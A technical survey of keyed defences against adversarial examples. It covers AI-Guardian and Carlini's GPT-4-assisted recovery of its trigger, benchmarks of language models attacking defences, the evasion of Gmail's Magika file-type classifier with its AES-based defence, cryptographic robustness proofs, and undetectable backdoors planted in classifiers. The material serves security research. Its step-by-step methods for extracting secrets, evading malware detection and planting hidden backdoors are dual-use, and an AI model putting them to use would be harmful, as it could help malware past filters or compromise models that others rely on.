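AI-Guardian has a different kind of secret. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, built it around a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour trained into a network. A particular pattern in the input, the trigger, makes the network give an answer that someone chose in advance. Backdoors are normally a form of attack, but here the owner plants one on purpose. The design has three secret parts:

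- a mask M, which is 1 for the pixels the software keeps and 0 for those it replaces
- a pattern Z, which fills the replaced pixels
- a permutation P of the class labels

Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z.

The owner trains the network f to give the true class y for an ordinary image and the permuted class P(y) for a stamped one. The service stamps every image it receives and translates the answer back, so the defended classifier is

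g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

Suppose P maps 3 to 7. The service stamps an image of a 3, the network classifies it as a 7, and the service returns 3. An attacker might find a perturbation that makes f classify the unstamped 3 as an 8. Zhu and colleagues observed that the trigger usually overrides such a perturbation, so the network should still output 7 once the service has stamped the image.

The AI-Guardian paper, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports that the defence cut the average success rate of various attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9%, and prediction took 0.36% longer. The paper also reports that existing tools for finding backdoors, such as Neural Cleanse and TABOR, could not recover the trigger. It lists as limitations that the owner has to keep the trigger safe and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee.

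### Recovering the trigger and the labels

Within months, Carlini recovered all three secrets in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023). His attacker can query the defended classifier, see its scores, and read the weights of f, so this isn't purely a query attack. The defence allows for such an attacker, since an owner may publish f for general use and keep only the trigger and the permutation secret.

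The attack on MNIST, whose images have 28 by 28 pixels, starts by recovering the mask. The attacker submits an all-black image and then 784 more, each with a single white pixel in a different place. If the white pixel lies under the trigger, the software overwrites it and the scores are identical to those for the black image; otherwise, the scores change. Because the attacker can test each pixel separately, 785 queries are enough to identify the mask among 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities.

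Finding the permutation takes no queries. For each pair of classes, the attacker runs ten steps of PGD to look for a single perturbation that makes f classify many images of one class as the other. Ten steps are too few for most pairs. But if the permutation maps 3 to 7, f has learned to classify a 3 with a fixed pattern as a 7, so a perturbation that turns 3s into 7s is much easier to find than one that turns them into any other digit. The attacker therefore takes the easiest target for each class as its permuted label.

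To find the pattern, the attacker fills the masked pixels in their own copy with a guess Z′, then adjusts Z′ by gradient descent until the copy gives the same scores as the service. MNIST has at most 784 unknown pixel values and each query returns ten scores, so about 78 images are enough. The attacker can reuse images from the mask recovery, so the total stays at 785 queries. Square Attack often needs more queries than that for a single image, whereas the recovered secrets work for every image.

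Carlini tested each recovery step on 100 models that he had trained with random secrets, and each succeeded every time. With the secrets in hand, the attacker can compute g and its gradients exactly and run ordinary PGD. On the official models from AI-Guardian's designers, with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, this reduced accuracy from a claimed 98% to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 92% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the remaining robustness as 8%, which seems to be the share of targeted attacks that failed.)

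### The designers' reply and the warning signs

AI-Guardian's designers accept that the attack works against their defence, but object that it needs the model's confidence scores, which a service can withhold. Returning only the label would stop the mask recovery as described, because one white pixel on a black image will rarely change the label.

Hiding the scores might not save the defence, though. An attacker could blend a 3 into an 8 until the label is about to flip. Changing a visible pixel could then flip it, while changing a masked pixel never would. This would take more queries, and Carlini did not test it. He also mentions an attack that makes no queries, so hiding the scores could not have stopped it. He says it worked well, though not as well as the published one, but gives no figures.

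Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked wrong to him. In those results, an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. An attacker who could change every pixel by twice its full range succeeded less than 30% of the time, despite being able to swap the image for any other. Larger perturbation budgets sometimes gave lower success rates. On MNIST, one attack succeeded on 20% of images at a budget of 0.75 but on under 10% at 1.0. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attacks must have been failing for some other reason.

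The designers also had not tried to extract the secret by querying the system, although Carlini and others had included this test in their 2019 checklist. They never defined the set of possible triggers (the key space) either, and only advised users to try different patterns. Without that definition, nobody can say how hard the trigger is to guess, or draw new triggers at random to test the defence properly.

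### GPT-4's part in the attack

Carlini wrote none of the attack code himself, apart from fixing bugs by hand when that was quicker. He described each step in English to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which also drafted parts of the paper. GPT-4 first re-implemented the defence from his description, before he had the original code. Later it translated the official models from one programming framework to another. It made several errors in the array shapes, of a kind Carlini says he has made hundreds of times.

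Carlini came up with the ideas for the attack, and some of them were bad. He tried to recover the pattern before he realised that he needed the permutation first, and GPT-4 wrote working code for this attack even though it could not succeed. An early version of the pattern recovery needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Carlini had no doubt that he could have written everything faster alone, and he noted that this break had fortunately not required new ideas.

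### From one defence to 75

Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could carry out the whole attack without such guidance. The benchmark directly tests the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues (2020) that nobody can automate fitting an attack to a defence. It contains 75 defences of image classifiers. Of these, 51 are research code as published, which the team found by filtering more than 600,000 papers down to 46 whose defences they could still run. The other 24 come from a self-study course, whose organisers had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse.

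The language model gets the source code of a defence, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the classifier. It can write and run programs to do this. The team counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. They split the task into four steps, and the table shows for how many of the 51 research defences each model completed each step.

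| Language model | Run the defence | Make it differentiable | One-step gradient attack | Full PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

The best model broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. On the course exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, or 75%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13. Much of the difference came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

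The remaining failures are more relevant to input transformations. When a defence contained a step with no obvious gradient, the models usually failed to find a smooth replacement for it. In one case, the model used the sum of the input pixels as a made-up gradient, which gave the attack no useful direction. When the gradients existed but were obfuscated, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never identified a fix. Giving a model the published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly help.

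These scores date from March 2025 and certainly no longer reflect what language models can do. Current models are several generations newer and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No newer scores on the benchmark seem to have been widely reported. Cost was already no obstacle in 2025, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

The benchmark supplies a working version of the whole classifier, so the language model never has to extract a secret, which is the hardest part of attacking a keyed defence. In the attack on AI-Guardian, Carlini worked out how to extract the secret, and GPT-4 only had to write the code.

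## AES preprocessing in Gmail's file-type classifier

The keyed defences so far have been research prototypes, mostly tested on photographs. Google uses a keyed defence in Gmail to protect a neural network that identifies attachment types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, describes the attack that prompted this defence. The team, which included Carlini, tried five other defences before choosing one that encrypts the network's input with a weakened form of AES.

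### Why the file type matters

Gmail can't afford to run its most thorough malware detectors on every attachment, so it works in three stages:

1. A fast scan looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. One or more classifiers decide what type of file the attachment is.
3. A detector that specialises in this type examines the file.

An attacker who gets a malicious PDF classified as a Windows program doesn't have to fool the PDF detector. Gmail sends the file to a detector for Windows programs instead, which will probably miss the malicious content.

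Older tools identify many file types by their magic bytes, a fixed sequence at a known place in the file. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) points out that these tools are easy to fool by editing those bytes. Google therefore added Magika to Gmail, a network with about a million weights that reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. According to *Magika* (2024), the network sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would otherwise not have scanned them. Its designers acknowledged that they had not built it to resist attacks.

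### A public model as the surrogate

Google published Magika's code and weights in February 2024 and announced the release in *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024). Gmail was using the same weights at the time of the attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners usually guard their models' parameters, but Magika's were public.

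For the defences, Nasr and colleagues assumed that Google would run a private model instead. The attacker knows the public model, the training code and the defence's algorithm, and can collect similar training data, but doesn't know the private weights, the random choices made in training or any secret key. The attacker can still attempt a transfer attack, for which the team trained surrogate models on data from a collection of 20 million files.

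The researchers measured attacks by the number of bytes changed. For malware, this count is useful only for comparing defences, because a file that still does its damage after 1,000 changes serves the attacker as well as one that does so after ten. Most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 changes in the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file.

### Thirteen bytes

The attack on the public model uses gradients to find influential bytes, tries new values for them and keeps the change that raises the loss most. Changing five bytes made the model misclassify 90% of the 1,130 files tested, ten for each of the 113 types Magika then supported.

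Some of those changes would have broken the file. The team therefore repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and JavaScript, and changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does. The attack then needed to change 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, to succeed 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of changes, it always succeeded.

With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a modified malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to fool older file-type tools and remove the file's extension, because Gmail uses extensions as well to choose a detector. A file without an extension may not open on the victim's computer, and some people would be wary of it.

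This test shows that misclassified malware can get through, but it was a single proof of concept. The team chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and they don't report whether Gmail would have blocked the unmodified file if it had also been sent without its extension.

### Five defences that did not hold up

The simplest defence is to retrain Magika with a different random seed and keep the new weights private. When the attacker used one surrogate model and changed ten bytes, the attack's success rate fell to 35%. But an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool them all. With enough surrogates, this worked almost as well as attacking the private model directly.

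Attacks built on the public model were less likely to fool a private model with a different architecture. The attacker again trained more surrogates, this time with one to four convolutional layers and various filter sizes. This improved transfer, though Nasr and colleagues note that it can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

They next shifted the three slices that the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths. The shifts act as a small secret key. A single surrogate did badly, but with up to 4,096 surrogates, each with its own random shifts, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also submit test files and see how the target classified them could narrow down the shifts and needed fewer surrogates. Nearly correct shifts work almost as well as the correct ones, and the same weakness let AprilPyone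 and Kiya search for a bit-flipping key step by step.

Adversarial training helped against attacks as small as those used in training, but the success rate approached 100% once the attacker changed more bytes. Accuracy on unmodified files fell from 99% to 97% when the team trained against 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. However, the team computed the training attacks on the public model rather than on the model being trained, so the result probably understates what adversarial training can do.

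The last of the five, similarity unpairing, changes the public model instead. Google would fine-tune the version it releases to minimise

L(f_public(x), y) + λ · cos(g_public, g_private),

where L is the usual classification loss, g_public and g_private are the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The cosine is high when the gradients point the same way, so the fine-tuned model stays accurate but becomes a worse guide to the private one. It hardly affected accuracy, but an attacker could fine-tune more models in the same way and attack them together, which greatly reduced the number of bytes needed.

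### Encrypting the input with a few rounds of AES

A cipher offers far more ways to preprocess a file than an attacker could cover with surrogates. Nasr and colleagues' defence works as follows:

1. Take the 1,536 bytes that Magika normally reads and cut them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. Encrypt every block with the same secret key, using AES with a reduced number of rounds.
3. Put the encrypted blocks back in their original order.
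4. Train the network on the result, and treat every later file the same way.

AES handles a block as a grid of four rows and four columns. It first combines the block with part of the key by exclusive-or, then repeats a round of four steps, which NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* defines:

- SubBytes replaces each byte with another from a fixed table.
- ShiftRows moves the bytes in the second, third and fourth rows by one, two and three places.
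- MixColumns replaces the four bytes of each column with four different mixtures of them.
- AddRoundKey combines the block with another value derived from the key.

AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) presents an improved attack on seven rounds, which a language model found without human help. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs and about as much work as 2⁹⁰ encryptions. A single round has no value as encryption, because anyone with a few blocks and their encrypted versions could work out the key. In Gmail, however, attackers don't see the encrypted blocks.

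### How far one changed byte spreads

Suppose that, after the first exclusive-or with the key, the first byte in a block is 82, and that an attacker's change makes it 83. SubBytes turns 82 into 0 but 83 into 237. If the other three bytes that MixColumns combines with this one are 0, the resulting column is (0, 0, 0, 0) for 82 and (193, 237, 237, 44) for 83. AddRoundKey then alters both columns, but they still differ in all four bytes. The attacker's change doesn't affect the other 12 bytes of the block.

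In the next round, ShiftRows moves the four changed bytes into four different columns, and MixColumns spreads each through its new column. After two full rounds, the change has reached all 16 bytes of the block. It doesn't spread to other blocks, because the software encrypts each block separately.

The AES standard omits MixColumns from the last round. This makes no difference to the security of the full cipher but matters a great deal when there is only one round, and the paper doesn't specify whether its single round includes MixColumns.

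| Rounds | Bytes changed if every round includes MixColumns | Bytes changed if the last round omits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | usually 16 | 16 |

Without MixColumns, one round would only replace each byte using a keyed table and move it to a fixed place. If 13 bytes changed in the file, 13 would change in the network's input, just as without the defence. With MixColumns, as many as 52 could change. The cipher doesn't move adversarial examples further from the original file in either case, and with mixing it may bring them closer. Nasr and colleagues warn that the full cipher would make the network too sensitive to even a single-bit change. Any protection has to come from the secret key, as with pixel shuffling.

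### Why the network can still recognise a file

Electronic codebook mode (ECB) encrypts each block separately with the same key. It is one of five modes in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques* (Dworkin, 2001). A drawback for secrecy is that identical blocks produce identical outputs. For example, if two letters have identical headers, their encrypted versions will partly match (TechTarget, *What is Electronic Code Book (ECB)?*).

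This helps a classifier. Every PNG image begins with the same 16 bytes, so with any fixed key and number of rounds, the first encrypted block is the same for every PNG. The network only has to learn that block to recognise the format.

Other file types are harder to classify. A PDF typically starts with eight fairly predictable bytes, such as "%PDF-1.5". After one round with mixing, each column of the encrypted block depends on two of these bytes and two of the eight that follow, so the header alone doesn't determine any part of the output. The network has to learn a separate pattern for each common continuation. A JavaScript file has no fixed header, and a word like "function" looks different depending on where in a block it falls. After two rounds, every output byte depends on all 16 input bytes, so two blocks that differ in one character no longer have anything recognisable in common.

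This is probably why accuracy fell significantly as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. They plot the drop without giving exact figures, and they considered it acceptable at one round. They also tried cipher block chaining (CBC), which combines each block with the encrypted version of the previous one, so that a change in one block affects all later ones. CBC reduced accuracy too much, and they report only the ECB results.

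They think the defence works because file types differ so much that the network can still tell them apart after some scrambling. They doubt it would work as well on tasks with subtler patterns. The poor accuracy of image classifiers trained on fully permuted photographs suggests they are right.

### Fifty bytes

To test one round of AES, the team trained 512 surrogates with different keys and random seeds, and searched for changes that would fool them all. An attacker with these resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The team tested transfer only with one round, so there is no evidence on whether more rounds would give more protection in return for the lost accuracy.

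The usual comparison, with 13 bytes and 90%, overstates the effect of encryption because that attacker had the exact weights Gmail was using. The fairer comparison is with a private model retrained without AES, where enough surrogates made the attack nearly as effective as a direct one. The difference is still large, so a keyed transformation clearly adds protection beyond hiding the weights, at least against this attack. Tests of secret patch embeddings for image classifiers left open whether it would.

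A likely reason is that two AES keys can't be close to each other in any useful way. With secret shifts, some of the 4,096 surrogates would have read almost the same bytes as the target, but no practical number of guessed AES keys would produce such a near match.

But such an attacker can probably do better than 20%. A change with a 20% chance of fooling each model would fool 512 independently trained ones with a probability of 0.2⁵¹², or about 2⁻¹¹⁸⁹. There are only about 2⁷¹⁴ ways to change 50 of 1,536 bytes, so it is very unlikely that any such change would fool all 512. If the attack had fooled all the surrogates, the same changes should therefore have fooled a similar target much more than 20% of the time. The search probably failed on the surrogates themselves for many files, perhaps because AES has no useful gradient. A better search might succeed more often.

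Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public model gives an attacker no advantage against the AES version, but the transfer test they describe uses only surrogates with guessed keys. That choice matters because, with pixel shuffling, an ordinary unkeyed network was a far better surrogate than one with a guessed key.

The defence's designers don't claim that it stops all transferable attacks, and they say that adversarial examples made on entirely unrelated models might still work. They aimed to keep the release of the public model from making Gmail easier to attack, and to make Magika hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of the pipeline.

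### What Google deployed

The version in Gmail uses one round of AES. It adds less than a microsecond per file, compared with about five milliseconds for the whole classification on a single processor, according to Google's *Magika* page. Three rounds would add well under a millisecond, so more rounds would be fast enough, but they would reduce accuracy.

A keyed defence suits Gmail better than phones or cars because the key and the private weights can stay on Google's servers. The network is also small, so it is easier to retrain with a new key.

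Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work against the deployed system. This is limited evidence for the defence, because those attacks relied on Gmail using the public weights, and replacing the weights alone would have weakened them. The abstract attributes the 50-byte result to the "defended production model", but the experiment appears to measure transfer between models trained for the study. The paper gives no measurements from Gmail after the change, such as how often it misclassifies malicious attachments or how much malware gets through. It also mentions only Gmail, although Magika sorts files for Google Drive and Safe Browsing too. Deployment shows that a keyed transformation can be fast and accurate enough for a very large service, but not how well it withstands real attackers.

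### Attackers with the weights or many queries

Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the defended system could still succeed, and that a direct attack works better than a transfer attack, but they give no success rates for either claim. They also didn't test an attacker who has the weights but not the key. Such an attacker could try parametric bypass approximation (PBA), although the substitute layer would have to learn a nonlinear function. A wrong key byte also corrupts only part of each block, because the defence uses one round of AES instead of the full cipher.

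They also did not report a query attack on the AES version, though they concede that a large enough search could get past it. The closest test changed bytes at random, without learning from the model's answers, and still fooled the defended model when it changed many bytes. This is a concern because an attacker can safely change many bytes in most file formats.

Querying Magika through Gmail would be inconvenient for an attacker. Someone who emails files to their own account learns only whether Gmail delivered them, not the file type or confidence score Magika assigned, and Google can block accounts that send a lot of malware. These restrictions, rather than AES, would provide much of the protection against such an attacker.

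No independent test of the defence seems to have appeared in 2026. Researchers still work with the public model. *MimeLens* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline for identifying file fragments.

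## Classifiers whose robustness does rest on a cryptographic assumption

None of the keyed defences described so far comes with a proof that fooling the classifier is as hard as breaking a cipher. Researchers have proved results of this kind for other classifiers, with inputs designed for the purpose. The main example is *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, in which Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether there is any task on which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube.

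### A classifier for signed inputs

The construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. No efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the signing key. The construction also uses an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to a string of bits that the original string can be recovered after some bits are flipped.

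The starting point can be any classification problem and any classifier h for it, however fragile. Write α for the error rate of h on unmodified inputs. Garg and colleagues then change the data, so that whoever supplies an input does the following:

1. Take an input x from the original problem.
2. Generate a new signing key and verification key for this input alone.
3. Sign x, which gives the signature σ.
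4. Stretch the verification key with the error-correcting code.
5. Release x, σ and the stretched key together, and keep the signing key secret.

The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. The attacker may flip a limited number of bits anywhere in the three parts, and wins if the classifier returns a wrong label, but not if it rejects the input.

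If the attacker changes x to an adversarial example x′, the old signature is no longer valid, and they can't make a new one under the same key. Changing only the signature is useless, because the classifier would still output h(x). The attacker could sign x′ with a key pair of their own, but would have to replace the stretched verification key, which takes more changes than the budget allows.

For example, suppose that a signature has 512 bits, and that the code stretches a 256-bit verification key to 25,600 bits and can correct any 2,560 errors. An efficient attacker who may flip 2,560 bits will almost never succeed on an input that h gets right. But if flipping 20 bits of x is enough to fool h, an attacker with unlimited computing power can flip those bits, search the 2⁵¹² possible signatures for a valid one, and write it over the old one. This flips at most 532 bits in total.

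So the adversarial examples exist, and only the difficulty of forging a signature keeps an efficient attacker from using them. The attacker can have the classifier's code and all its weights, because the only secret is the signing key, which the classifier never uses.

### Turning an attack into a forgery

The proof is a reduction. Suppose that an efficient attacker fools the new classifier noticeably more often than α. Consider a forger who has a verification key without its signing key, and who may ask for a signature on one message. The forger can use the attacker as follows:

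1. Draw an input x from the original problem and ask for a signature σ on it.
2. Stretch the verification key and give the attacker x, σ and the stretched key, which together look exactly like a normal input.
3. Take the attacker's altered version, with x′ in place of x and σ′ in place of σ.
4. Submit σ′ as a forged signature on x′.

If the attack succeeded within the budget, the altered key still decodes to the original one. The classifier didn't reject the input, so σ′ must be a valid signature on x′. If x′ is the same as x, the wrong label came from h itself, which happens with probability at most α. If x′ is different, the forger now has a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. Therefore

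P(attack succeeds) ≤ α + P(forgery succeeds).

For a secure signature scheme, the last term is negligible, which means it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. No similar argument supports the pixel-shuffling defence, and the parametric bypass approximation attack fooled its classifier without recovering the key.

### Rejecting tampered inputs

The guarantee depends on the option to reject. An attacker can't cause a wrong label but can easily make the classifier reject an input, because flipping any bit of x almost certainly invalidates the signature. The usual measure of robust accuracy doesn't count a rejected input as correctly classified, so this classifier would score about 0% at a perturbation budget of one bit.

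Some systems, such as one that has to react to a traffic sign, can't reject inputs, so Garg and colleagues give a second construction that always answers 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded string x, an encoded verification key and n copies of a signature. Every copy is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and the same invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid signature.

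An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by damaging all n copies, which takes more changes than the budget allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes just one valid signature, but an efficient attacker can't forge one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find one by search and overwrite a single copy with it, so every 0 is misclassified. If the two labels are equally common, the classifier is then no better than random guessing. However, the task is entirely artificial, since the label depends only on whether the signature is valid and not on the content of x.

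### What the proofs assume

Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Both constructions also need signatures that are very short compared with the rest of the input, so that an unlimited attacker can replace one cheaply. For this, Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption. (Ordinary one-way functions should be enough for a smaller gap between the two attackers, because the designer can use a longer code without lengthening the signature.)

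They also prove a converse, which assumes that unlimited attackers fool some classifier noticeably more often than efficient ones can, and that an efficient program can generate the data. After training the classifier and drawing a test input, one can write the question "is there an adversarial example within the budget?" as a logical formula whose solutions are adversarial examples. Solutions exist more often than an efficient algorithm can find them. Combining many such formulas widens this gap until the combined formulas almost always have a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

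If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could solve all these formulas. Proving this kind of robustness without any assumption would therefore also prove that P is not equal to NP, so for now such proofs need an assumption. This argument doesn't yield one-way functions, which would require a way to generate each hard formula together with its solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies that one-way functions exist.

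### Why this does not work for photographs

The proof requires an honest party to sign and encode every input before the attacker can modify it. Nobody does this for photographs submitted to a classifier, and the attacker is often the person submitting them. Because every input comes with its own verification key, that attacker could generate a key pair, sign an adversarial image and pass the check. The theorem excludes this attack only by assuming that the attacker starts from someone else's signed input and can change a limited number of bits.

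Accepting only signatures from trusted cameras would prevent this, but the classifier would then have to reject all other photographs, including any that had been cropped or recompressed. It would still accept a signed photograph of a stop sign covered with misleading stickers. The underlying classifier h is as fragile as before, and the signature shows only that nobody has changed the image since the camera signed it.

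If the supplier of the data can add that much redundancy, they could get more protection more simply by encoding the whole image with an error-correcting code, which the classifier would decode before applying h. With a long enough code, even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't change the decoded image within the same perturbation budget. The signed construction is therefore valuable as a proof that computational hardness can help, rather than as a practical way to protect data.

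A keyed transformation, unlike a signature, acts on the image after the attacker has changed it. It has no record of the original image, so it can't tell that anything has changed. Garg and colleagues list robustness for natural problems such as image classification as an open question. They also describe an earlier result that limits the approach. If the parts of an input are statistically independent, and the budget counts how many of them the attacker changes, efficient attackers can find adversarial examples with relatively few changes. Hardness then offers little protection. (The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so this result doesn't settle the question for images.)

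### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn efficiently

Computational hardness can also prevent the defender from finding a robust classifier. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing power can identify it from relatively few examples. This makes lack of data a less likely explanation.

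They then constructed a task on which the obstacle to learning a robust classifier is computation. The two classes differ along a few hidden directions in high-dimensional data that otherwise looks like Gaussian noise. The data also contains an easy clue to the label, which a small perturbation can erase. A simple linear classifier can learn the clue, but a robust classifier has to find the hidden directions. The proof of hardness needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most standard learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, are of this kind.

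Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues extended the result to all efficient algorithms by adding a cryptographic assumption (*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, 2018). In their classification task, one class consists of random bits and the other of outputs from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Someone who knows two secret prime numbers can tell the classes apart, but without them the task is as hard as quadratic residuosity, a standard problem in number theory.

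Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out a weakness in this example. Even with the primes, the only known efficient classifier tries every combination of flipped bits, so it can cope with only a small, fixed number of them. They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes. Their main example uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns a string x into one bit in a way that nobody without the key k can efficiently distinguish from random choices. The two classes are

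class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))
class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))).

The first bit gives away the label, so learning to classify unaltered inputs is trivial. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every input, and the classifier then has to decode the rest and compare the last bit with F_k(x). A classifier with k built in can do this even after the attacker has flipped an eighth of all the bits. A defender who has only examples to learn from doesn't have k, and would have to predict F_k on new strings, which no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing. A network can't learn from strongly encrypted inputs for much the same reason.

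In a second example, the learner must distinguish the codewords of a random linear code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. An efficient learner can classify clean inputs and generate new ones, but loses all useful accuracy once an attacker adds noise. This result assumes that learning parity with noise, the problem of distinguishing noisy codewords from random strings, is hard. In a third example, no efficient robust classifier exists, because classifying an input without its first bit requires computing a function that is hard to compute.

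| Task | Basis for the hardness | Changes that a robust classifier can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions in Gaussian-like data | Proof for statistical query algorithms only | Any fixed distance |
| Generator outputs or random bits | Quadratic residuosity | A fixed number of bits, with the known efficient method |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | One-way functions | One eighth of the bits |
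| Codewords or their opposites | Learning parity with noise | About √m of m bits |
| Encoded hard-to-compute function | Functions that are hard on average | A constant fraction of the bits, but not efficiently |

Degwekar and colleagues also prove that any task with a robust classifier that is efficient to run but hard to learn would yield a one-way function. When an attacker perturbs inputs from both classes, the robust classifier can still separate the two sets of results, but no efficient learner can. Any such pair is enough to build a one-way function. They would be surprised if cryptography emerged from ordinary image classification, so they suspect that where robust classifiers exist for natural tasks, efficient algorithms can find them. Their definition of "hard" requires one efficient attack to defeat every efficient learner, so a task could be hard in a weaker sense without producing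 any cryptography.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives this optimism some support for data that follows an exact Gaussian distribution. It measures a classifier's fragility by a number K such that the share of inputs within distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr for every r. Its algorithm learns a classifier that is robust to within a constant factor of this bound and has error at most ε above that of the best classifier with the given K. For small enough r, the algorithm takes about d^(K²/ε²) steps in d dimensions, leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the known running time for learning without robustness.

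It doesn't contradict the hard examples, whose data only resembles a Gaussian or consists of encoded bits. It is also far from practical, because the exponent is already about 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Someone who trains classifiers for others can use the same cryptographic tools to plant weaknesses. The first construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds the verification key of a signature scheme into a classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid.

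In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, the trainer could use the lowest bit of 512 colour values for the signature and all the remaining bits for the message. Anyone with the signing key could then change the label of any image by changing colour values by at most one grey level each.

Without that key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An inspector who reads the weights might still notice the signature check. Seeing images that activate the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature fits only one message. AI-Guardian, in contrast, used the same trigger for every image. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

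If the original classifier was robust, the backdoored one has an adversarial example near every input, but only the holder of the signing key can find it. Designers of keyed defences hope for this situation. Here, however, the classifier was already robust without the cryptography, which only introduced the adversarial examples.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that classifies an input x by the sign of

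Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer normally draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer instead draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector s, every product gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign, so the sum and the predicted class reverse too. Detecting the altered vectors is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The same s works for every input, unlike a signature, so anyone who sees an input before and after s is added can subtract one from the other and learn s.

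These constructions also limit what inspection can prove. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. A sound certification test must reject the backdoored classifier, because it has adversarial examples. If the test is efficient, it must almost always reject the honestly trained classifier too, since otherwise it would distinguish the two and the backdoor would be detectable.

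Changing a classifier can help even when inspecting it can't reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input removes backdoors that change the input by up to a chosen distance, although accuracy falls as that distance grows. Lange and colleagues describe later work showing how to neutralise backdoors without detecting them when the honest classifier is a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

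Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the random Fourier features construction gives the trainer no real advantage, because someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong. Their own construction, from July 2026, gives the trainer a provable advantage and applies to deep networks. It requires integer inputs and a fixed first layer that multiplies the n input values by a random Gaussian matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

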